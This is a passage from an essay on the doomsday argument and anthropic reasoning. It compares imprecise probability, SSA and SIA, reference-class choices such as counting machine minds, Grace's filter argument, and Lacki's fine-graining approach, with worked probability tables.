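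Benétreau-Dupin proposes representing ignorance with a set of probability functions, an approach known as *imprecise probability*. He explains it with the philosopher James Joyce's analogy of a committee. Each member has precise probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem on the same evidence, but the committee's opinion includes only what all the members agree on.

Applied to birth ranks, Gott's prior gives a 95% chance that the total number of humans will be no more than 20 times the number born so far, or about 2.3 trillion. Benétreau-Dupin replaces this prior with a committee whose members use priors proportional to 1/N^γ, with a different γ greater than 1 for each. He says that the members' 95% limits grow without bound as γ approaches 1, so that they can't agree on any limit. This is a mistake. Each member's limit is

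20^(1/γ) × births so far

which is always less than Gott's, so the whole committee would accept his forecast.

The conclusion does hold for a broader committee, which his conditions seem to allow. Let each member start by treating every total up to some maximum M as equally likely, and let different members choose different maximums, however large. If r people have been born so far, a member with a maximum of at least 20r ends up with

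P(total > 20r) = ln(M / 20r) / ln(M / r)

For some of the members, this gives:

| Maximum total, as a multiple of births so far | Chance of passing 2.3 trillion, before using birth rank | After using birth rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 81% | 35% |
| 1 million | 99.998% | 78% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | almost 100% | 99% |

Every member who thought a larger total was possible is now less confident of it. But the members' probabilities still range from zero to almost one, so the committee has no opinion on whether humanity will pass 2.3 trillion births and predicts neither an early end nor a long future.

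Carter and Leslie's version of the doomsday argument partly survives. Every member who thinks both totals possible will still shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards 200 billion humans and away from 200 trillion, but members who started with different odds will end with different odds.

The philosopher John Norton objects that being ignorant means holding none of the possible beliefs, not all of them at once. Benétreau-Dupin answers that the committee represents a single state of belief, made up of what its members agree on. A more practical problem is that evidence can never change the overall view of a committee containing every possible probability function, because some members would barely shift under any realistic amount of evidence. Statisticians therefore leave out the most extreme members and settle for "near-ignorance".

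Leaving out some members can make a forecast possible again. If no remaining member's maximum is more than a million times the births so far, every member will be at least 95% sure that the total is below about 500,000 times the births so far. This limit mostly reflects where somebody decided to cap the maximum. Anyone acting on the committee's opinion also needs a decision rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result, and different rules can lead to different actions.

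Ćirković and Balbi say that their own view could be restated in these terms, with our ignorance of the future represented by many probability functions instead of one. Evidence can still reduce the differences between these functions. If they all incorporate the waste-heat limit, they should give roughly the same latest date for the end of growth in energy use on Earth, but they could still differ completely on what comes after it.

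## Who counts as an observer like us

Even if we agree on how likely each possible future is, we still have to decide who belongs in the reference class. The calculations so far counted people on a plateau as observers like us, which is reasonable if they live much as we do. Machines, and descendants who have rebuilt their own minds, are harder to classify.

Suppose three futures are equally likely. In one, humans die out now, after 117 billion births. In another, they live on a plateau for 10,000 years, which brings the total to 1,442 billion. In the third, humans have no more children, but 117 trillion machine minds come after them. Under SSA, the probabilities become

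| Who counts | Extinction | Transition to machines | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and machines | 92% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Humans only | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Humans born before growth ends | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If machines count as observers like us, our position is strong evidence against a future full of them, because in that future a random observer would almost certainly be a machine. If they don't count, a transition leaves exactly as many observers like us as extinction does, so our position isn't evidence for one over the other. If the class contains only people born before growth ends, all of its members live when we do or earlier in every future, so we can't learn from our position which future is more likely.

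A forecast of extinction could therefore depend on whether machines would be conscious. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives an example that makes this look absurd. God tosses a coin. On heads he creates ten humans, and on tails he creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You find you are human. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, you should be 99% confident of heads, but if they don't, you should stay at 50%. To choose between these figures, you would need to know about the mental abilities of chimpanzees, even though you already know you aren't one.

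### Bostrom's test for a reference class

Bostrom doesn't think there is one correct class. In his book *Anthropic Bias*, he replaces observers with "observer-moments", brief stretches of one observer's experience. He then asks which observer-moments you should include when you treat your present one as a random draw.

The narrowest choice is to count only the moments that feel exactly like this one. *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* points out that this works in puzzles where someone's memory is erased, but that the doomsday argument needs a much wider class. Science seems to need a wider class too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains in its review of Bostrom's book that, in a vast enough universe, a black hole somewhere will probably produce a brain that makes whatever observation we pick. Every theory of such a universe then predicts that somebody sees what we see, so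 to test these theories we have to compare ourselves with observers who see something else.

Between these limits, Bostrom tests an argument by varying the class and checking whether the conclusion stays about the same. He thinks the respectable scientific uses of SSA pass. The doomsday argument fails because it works only for someone who puts many moments from the far future in the same class as their own. Bostrom allows people to leave those moments out, but he doesn't show that including them is a mistake, so he makes the argument optional rather than refuting it.

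The cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) thinks the ambiguity is harmless. In *Apocalypse Now?*, he ranks people by how far north they were born. He was born in Scotland, at about 56°N. The number of British people born south of him is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him, and he could do the same for Europe or the world. Each class gives an estimate of its own size, so the estimates don't conflict. It would be a mistake, though, to pick a landmark because it is close by. Few people live between you and the nearest coast, but that doesn't mean few live on the other side of you. Simpson says that counting from the invention of nuclear weapons makes the same mistake.

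This is a good rule, and it counts against starting the count with industry or electronics. But it doesn't help us choose between extinction and a transition, because we can't infer anything about machines from an estimate of how many humans are still to come. If we instead count all conscious creatures, including most animals, so many have already lived that another 117 trillion would hardly make us early.

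### Counting your existence as evidence

SIA removes the problem of the chimpanzees. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first suggested the idea in 1992, and Bartha and Hitchcock later defended it, as did Olum, a physicist at Tufts University.

Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, you should be 50% confident of heads before you see your room number and 99% confident afterwards. Olum thinks you should start out 99% confident of tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. Seeing your room number then lowers your confidence in tails to 50%.

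Olum defends this with two versions of an experiment with a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks volunteers at random, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Everyone agrees that if she picks you, tails is more likely. In the second, she guarantees you a place before the toss, and then SSA alone gives the right answer. But she can guarantee places to at most ten people, whereas everyone God creates has the same reason as you to believe whatever you believe. Olum therefore concludes that being created is like being picked at random.

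The weak point is the pool of volunteers, because human history has nothing like it, or like the queue in the shooting room. Olum answers that we should treat possible people in the same way as actual ones, which is the central point in dispute.

If he is right, the argument for an early end loses its force. Take the case in which births have always grown at 2% a year. A world with a 10,000-year plateau has 201 times as many people as one that crashes when growth ends. Starting with a 1% probability for the crash, the odds change as follows:

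| Stage | Crash | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 99 |
| After counting your existence | 1 | 19,899 |
| After learning that you live during growth | 1 | 99 |

Your existence favours the plateau by 201 to 1 and your date favours the crash by the same factor, so the probability of a crash returns to 1%. With the actual history of births, both factors are about 12. They cancel exactly because the same number of people live during growth in both worlds. More generally, SSA and SIA together favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers it puts in our situation, regardless of any observers it puts elsewhere. Including machines or chimpanzees in the reference class changes both factors equally, so they still cancel.

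Olum also argues that rejecting SIA has strange consequences, including one he takes from Bostrom. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would badly damage Earth but leave survivors. We firmly resolve to colonise space if it explodes, and not otherwise. Under SSA alone, an explosion would place us among the first tiny fraction of humanity, so our resolution makes the explosion less likely. It would even make it less likely that the star had already exploded, with its light still on its way to us.

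### The price of SIA

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have two remaining theories of the universe, which the evidence supports equally, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Even if a test that errs one time in a million favoured the smaller universe, the philosopher would still back the larger one at a million to one. *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* quotes an even more extreme case, in which SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite.

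Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's conclusion, but adds that theories might deserve lower starting probabilities in proportion to the size of the universe they describe. Similarly, if a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for a dollar today, you probably refuse, and you still refuse if the offer is $10 million, so your trust in the stranger must fall at least as fast as the offer rises.

But this discount mustn't apply to the length of human history. If we divide the plateau's starting probability by 201 because it has 201 times as many people, we restore the shift that SIA was supposed to cancel. Olum would need a reason to penalise large universes without penalising long futures.

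SSA can be just as presumptuous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two theories that place the Earth at the centre of a finite universe, with a trillion times as many observers in one as in the other. SIA favours neither, since only one planet can be at the centre, but SSA favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one.

In 2010, Katja Grace raised a problem with SIA that bears more directly on our future, arguing that SIA produces its own doomsday prediction. Something stops nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread through their galaxies. This obstacle, known as the *filter*, could come before our stage of development or after it.

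Suppose there are a million suitable planets, and only one of them will produce a civilisation that spreads. If the filter is early, only that planet reaches our stage, and it succeeds. If the filter is late, all million reach our stage and 999,999 then fail. The late filter puts a million times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one, and we should expect to fail.

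This doesn't contradict the cancellation. The crash and the plateau followed the same growth phase, so they had equally many observers like us, whereas early and late filters result in different numbers of them. Grace's argument also depends on the absence of visible aliens as evidence that a strong filter exists. Failing to pass the filter needn't mean collapse, since a civilisation that settles on a modest plateau and never leaves its solar system has also failed.

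### Simpson's doomsday argument

Simpson claims that his version of the doomsday argument works whether or not we accept SIA. He treats each civilisation as an urn and its people as balls, numbered from 1 in each urn. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one. If it is numbered 3, we should favour arrangements with many 3s. Suppose there were twenty balls in ten urns. Five urns with three balls each and five with one each would contain five 3s, while one urn with 11 balls and nine with one each would contain only one.

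When he averages over a wide range of possible civilisation sizes, the chance that at least B more people will be born is

r / (r + B)

where r is the number born so far. This is Gott's rule with births as the clock. Taking r to be about 100 billion, with 140 million births a year, he gets a median future of about 700 years. He also gets a 13% chance that humanity won't survive the 21st century, and describes the risk as about 0.2% a year. In his conclusion he says it exceeds 0.2%, but 13% over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100 works out at about 0.17% a year.

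The larger problem is that he avoids the effect of SIA by holding the total number of observers fixed and letting the number of civilisations vary. If a civilisation that reaches a plateau has 201 times as many people as one that crashes, the same total could make up 201 civilisations that crash or one that reaches a plateau. Far more people live during growth in the universe where civilisations crash, and SIA doesn't offset this because the totals are equal.

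If we hold the number of civilisations fixed instead, the same number of people live during growth in both universes. The universe with plateaus has 201 times as many people overall, so SIA cancels the shift as before. This comparison seems more natural, because the number of civilisations depends on things like chemistry and evolution, and it is hard to see why there should be 201 times fewer of them if they last longer. Simpson says that a given total is equally likely to come from one large group or many small ones, but his result depends on this assumption, which needs defending.

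Even if his argument worked, it would show what usually happens to civilisations, not what will happen to ours. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin make a similar point about a cosmic version of the doomsday argument in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. They think the cosmic version should make us worry more about dangers common to civilisations everywhere. For example, the possibility that supernovas are deadlier than we believe should concern us more than the possibility that a particular nearby star will explode.

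### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki's *Are We Typical?* (2007) objects to treating our existence as a random draw. Suppose one theory predicts intelligent life in Jupiter's atmosphere and another predicts none. Because Jupiter is so large, Jovians would far outnumber us if the first theory were true. Sean Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) gives a similar example, with a 50% chance that Jovians exist and a trillion of them alive today if they do. Under SSA, finding that you are human lowers the probability that Jovians exist from 50% to about 0.8%.

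Hartle and Srednicki think it absurd to learn about Jupiter in this way. Lacki notes that a defender of SSA could call the inference a success, because Jupiter does appear to be uninhabited. But astronomers had to look at Jupiter to find that out.

Hartle and Srednicki call the error the *selection fallacy*. Both theories can predict the same number of humans, and humans are all we have observed, so our existence doesn't favour either theory. They add that if finding yourself human were the result of a random draw from the solar system's inhabitants, the two of them would count as two draws and give far stronger evidence against Jovians than one would, but they obviously weren't drawn independently.

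They also give a simple case in which we already know that we are unusual. Nearly all compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kilograms are presumably lumps of rock or ice, and very few can read. Nobody concludes from this that there must be fewer rocks than geologists think. A theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical, and where we can check whether we are typical, we don't need to assume that we are. For example, the world economy has grown much faster since the Industrial Revolution than it did for most of history, so we already know that we live at an unusual time compared with the past.

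The physicist Don Page agrees that a theory that makes us atypical can still be credible, if it was probable enough to begin with. But in *Typicality Defended* (2007), he thinks that Hartle and Srednicki ask the wrong question about the evidence. Suppose a theory predicts 1,000 regions, each with one observer. One observer sees red and the other 999 see blue. You see red. Hartle and Srednicki ask how likely it is that somebody sees red, which is certain, while Page asks how likely it is that an observation is of red, which is 1 in 1,000. He requires that each theory's probabilities for all possible observations add up to 1.

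His main reason is that science would otherwise be too easy. The theory that everything possible exists would fit any evidence perfectly, because it predicts with certainty that somebody sees what we see. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang make a related objection in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007). On Hartle and Srednicki's approach, an experiment is less conclusive the more other laboratories there are, since one of them might get any given result by chance. Building a second laboratory would therefore weaken the results from both.

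Each side is right about its own example. We must be able to reject a theory on which our result would be a rare fluke, but we shouldn't be able to rule out Jovians just because we are human. Carroll's paper suggests treating ourselves as typical only among observers who share our data. We know we aren't Jovians, so they are excluded from the comparison. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), keep a wider reference class and use SIA to get the same result, though they call SIA somewhat controversial.

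Under Hartle and Srednicki's approach, living during fast growth gives no reason to favour a crash over a plateau, because people live through fast growth in both cases. Under Page's approach, living during growth is 201 times as likely if a crash follows as if a plateau does, provided everyone on the plateau counts. Neither side provides a simple test for whether a fact about ourselves is more like the result of an experiment or more like being human.

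### The Noonday Argument

Lacki starts with a parody of Gott's rule, in which a student asks a teacher how many people are still to be born. The teacher replies that Copernicus taught us not to place ourselves at the centre, so we are probably not at the centre of history. If our place in the order of births is random, there is only a 5% chance that it falls in the middle twentieth. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is either below roughly 99 billion, and could be zero, or above roughly 120 billion, and could be countless trillions.

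Gott's 95% interval leaves out the two ends of history, while the Noonday Argument leaves out the middle. Both are correct for 95% of people, as is an argument that leaves out any other 5%. So being right for 95% of people doesn't by itself give us a reason to doubt a long future. In the Bayesian version of the doomsday argument, that reason comes from a factor of 1/N, where N is the total number of people. Lacki shows that the same factor appears if we count ranks from the middle of history, so the argument doesn't depend on the beginning being special.

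He then shows what follows from applying this factor without restriction. Suppose you give a one in a billion chance to *solipsism*, the view that you are the only conscious being. If all 109 billion people were conscious, the chance of being you in particular was 1 in 109 billion, but if you are the only conscious being, it was certain. Your confidence in solipsism should therefore rise to about 99%.

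#### What happens and where you are

Lacki thinks the mistake is to mix physical and indexical facts. A *physical* fact is one that an outsider could include in a complete description of the world. An *indexical* fact, such as "today is Monday", is only about where you are in that description.

Lacki explains the difference with variants of a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. You take part in an experiment that runs either on Monday only or on Monday and Tuesday. You wake each day with no memory of any earlier day, and you don't know which version is running. Then you learn that today is Monday. Under SSA, this doubles the odds of the short version, because only half of the wakings in the long version are on a Monday. Lacki says it should not change the odds, since both versions include a waking on Monday.

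If the experimenters instead wake you on only one of the two days in the long version, and you can't tell in advance which, your waking on Monday is a physical event that might not have happened. It was certain in the short version but had a 50% chance in the long one, so it does favour the short version by two to one. Lacki thinks our place in history resembles the original experiment, because both a short and a long human history include people living in 2026.

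#### Fine-graining

To apply this distinction, Lacki divides each theory into detailed versions that specify who observes what, a step he calls *fine-graining*. Suppose 100 people at a conference each draw a ball from an urn and put it back. The urn holds either one ball, numbered 1, or ten balls, numbered 1 to 10. You draw number 1. Even if the urn holds ten balls, somebody was almost sure to draw that number, so it may seem that you learn nothing unless you assume that you are typical.

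But the people at the conference have names, so we can list who drew which ball. With ten balls there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and you draw number 1 in a tenth of them. With one ball there is only one list, and you draw number 1 in it. Drawing number 1 therefore favours the single ball by ten to one. Lacki gets Page's result for experiments by counting lists in this way, without assuming that anyone is typical.

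Counting gives a different result for birth ranks. Someone with your memories of the 21st century couldn't have been born in the Stone Age or in the year 12,000. Anyone with those memories has a birth rank close to yours, whether human history is short or long. Learning your rank therefore rules out the same share of the detailed versions of each theory, and the doomsday shift disappears. Solipsism also loses its advantage, because it divides into versions according to which person is the only conscious one, and only one of these fits your case.

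Lacki handles uncertainty about where you are by keeping a separate set of probabilities for each place you might be and averaging them. As you learn more, he gives more weight to the places that are still possible. A theory that seemed improbable only because it had many other places can then become more probable again.

An outsider is in a different position. Suppose an alien looks for the nearest technological society and arrives at a random point in its history. The arrival is a physical event, and a longer history contains more dates on which it could happen, so an early arrival is evidence that the society will be short-lived. This evidence disappears if the alien could have missed the society altogether, because a long-lived society is also easier to find.

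Lacki keeps two parts of Copernican reasoning. We can start by treating the places where we might be as equally likely, and we can often expect others to get the results we get because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. But he doesn't think we can use our own existence to estimate how long humanity will last or whether aliens live in places unlike the Earth. *Against Self-Location* (2024) is more broadly sceptical, holding that probabilities about where we are in the world aren't objective enough for such scientific uses.

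Lacki's method has drawbacks too. In the original Sleeping Beauty experiment, you start out 50% confident of the short version. Learning that it is Monday leaves you at 50%, and learning that it is Tuesday would take you to zero. Your confidence can fall but never rise, so you should arguably have started lower. He accepts that the method is not strictly Bayesian.

He also discusses a variant in which the short version wakes you on one day, either Monday or Tuesday. Without a correction, learning the day favours the long version whichever day it is. He fixes this by adding "virtual observers" to the short version, but says it is unclear what they are and that he still needs a full theory of where to put them. The method also assumes that observers could be in only a finite number of places. He explains well why the doomsday argument might fail, but has not yet finished a replacement for SSA.

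### Using everything we know

We may also know enough about our situation not to need the assumption that we are typical. Olum points out that we are in danger now because we have the technology to destroy ourselves and lack good safeguards, and that it hardly matters how many people lived before we had that technology. He thinks a sensible forecast has two peaks, unlike a smooth curve such as Gott's. We might die out or lose our technology fairly soon, but if we don't, we may well colonise the galaxy and last for a very long time.

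Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, turns this into a general rule. The rule is to use all your evidence, including every detail of your memories, and ask how likely each theory makes it that somebody with exactly that evidence exists. Neal leaves out the factor of 1/N that Brewer and colleagues include. A crash and a plateau follow the same period of growth, so someone with your memories is equally likely to exist in both cases, and the date therefore doesn't favour either. But Neal's rule has trouble distinguishing between theories in a universe so large that someone with your memories is sure to exist whichever theory is true.

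Someone who keeps SSA can still let direct evidence outweigh it. Given the actual history of births, SSA favours a crash over a 10,000-year plateau by about 12 to 1, and a lot of ordinary evidence is at least that strong. Suppose we found records of 20 civilisations that had reached our stage, and all of them had gone on to a plateau. If half of all civilisations crashed, the probability of such a record would be about one in a million, so it would far outweigh the 12 to 1. Records of 20 crashes would be equally strong evidence for a crash. We have no such records, but we can study nuclear arsenals, diseases and birth rates, and what we learn should change the odds in the same way.

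This works much less well for very large futures. Lacki notes that if people who spread between the stars count as observers like us, SSA can weigh against such a future by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1. No realistic observation is reliable enough to overcome those odds. If astronomers announced that they had found a civilisation filling a whole galaxy, the chance that they had faked the data might be one in a billion, but someone who applied SSA to all intelligent beings would still have to conclude that the data were fake.
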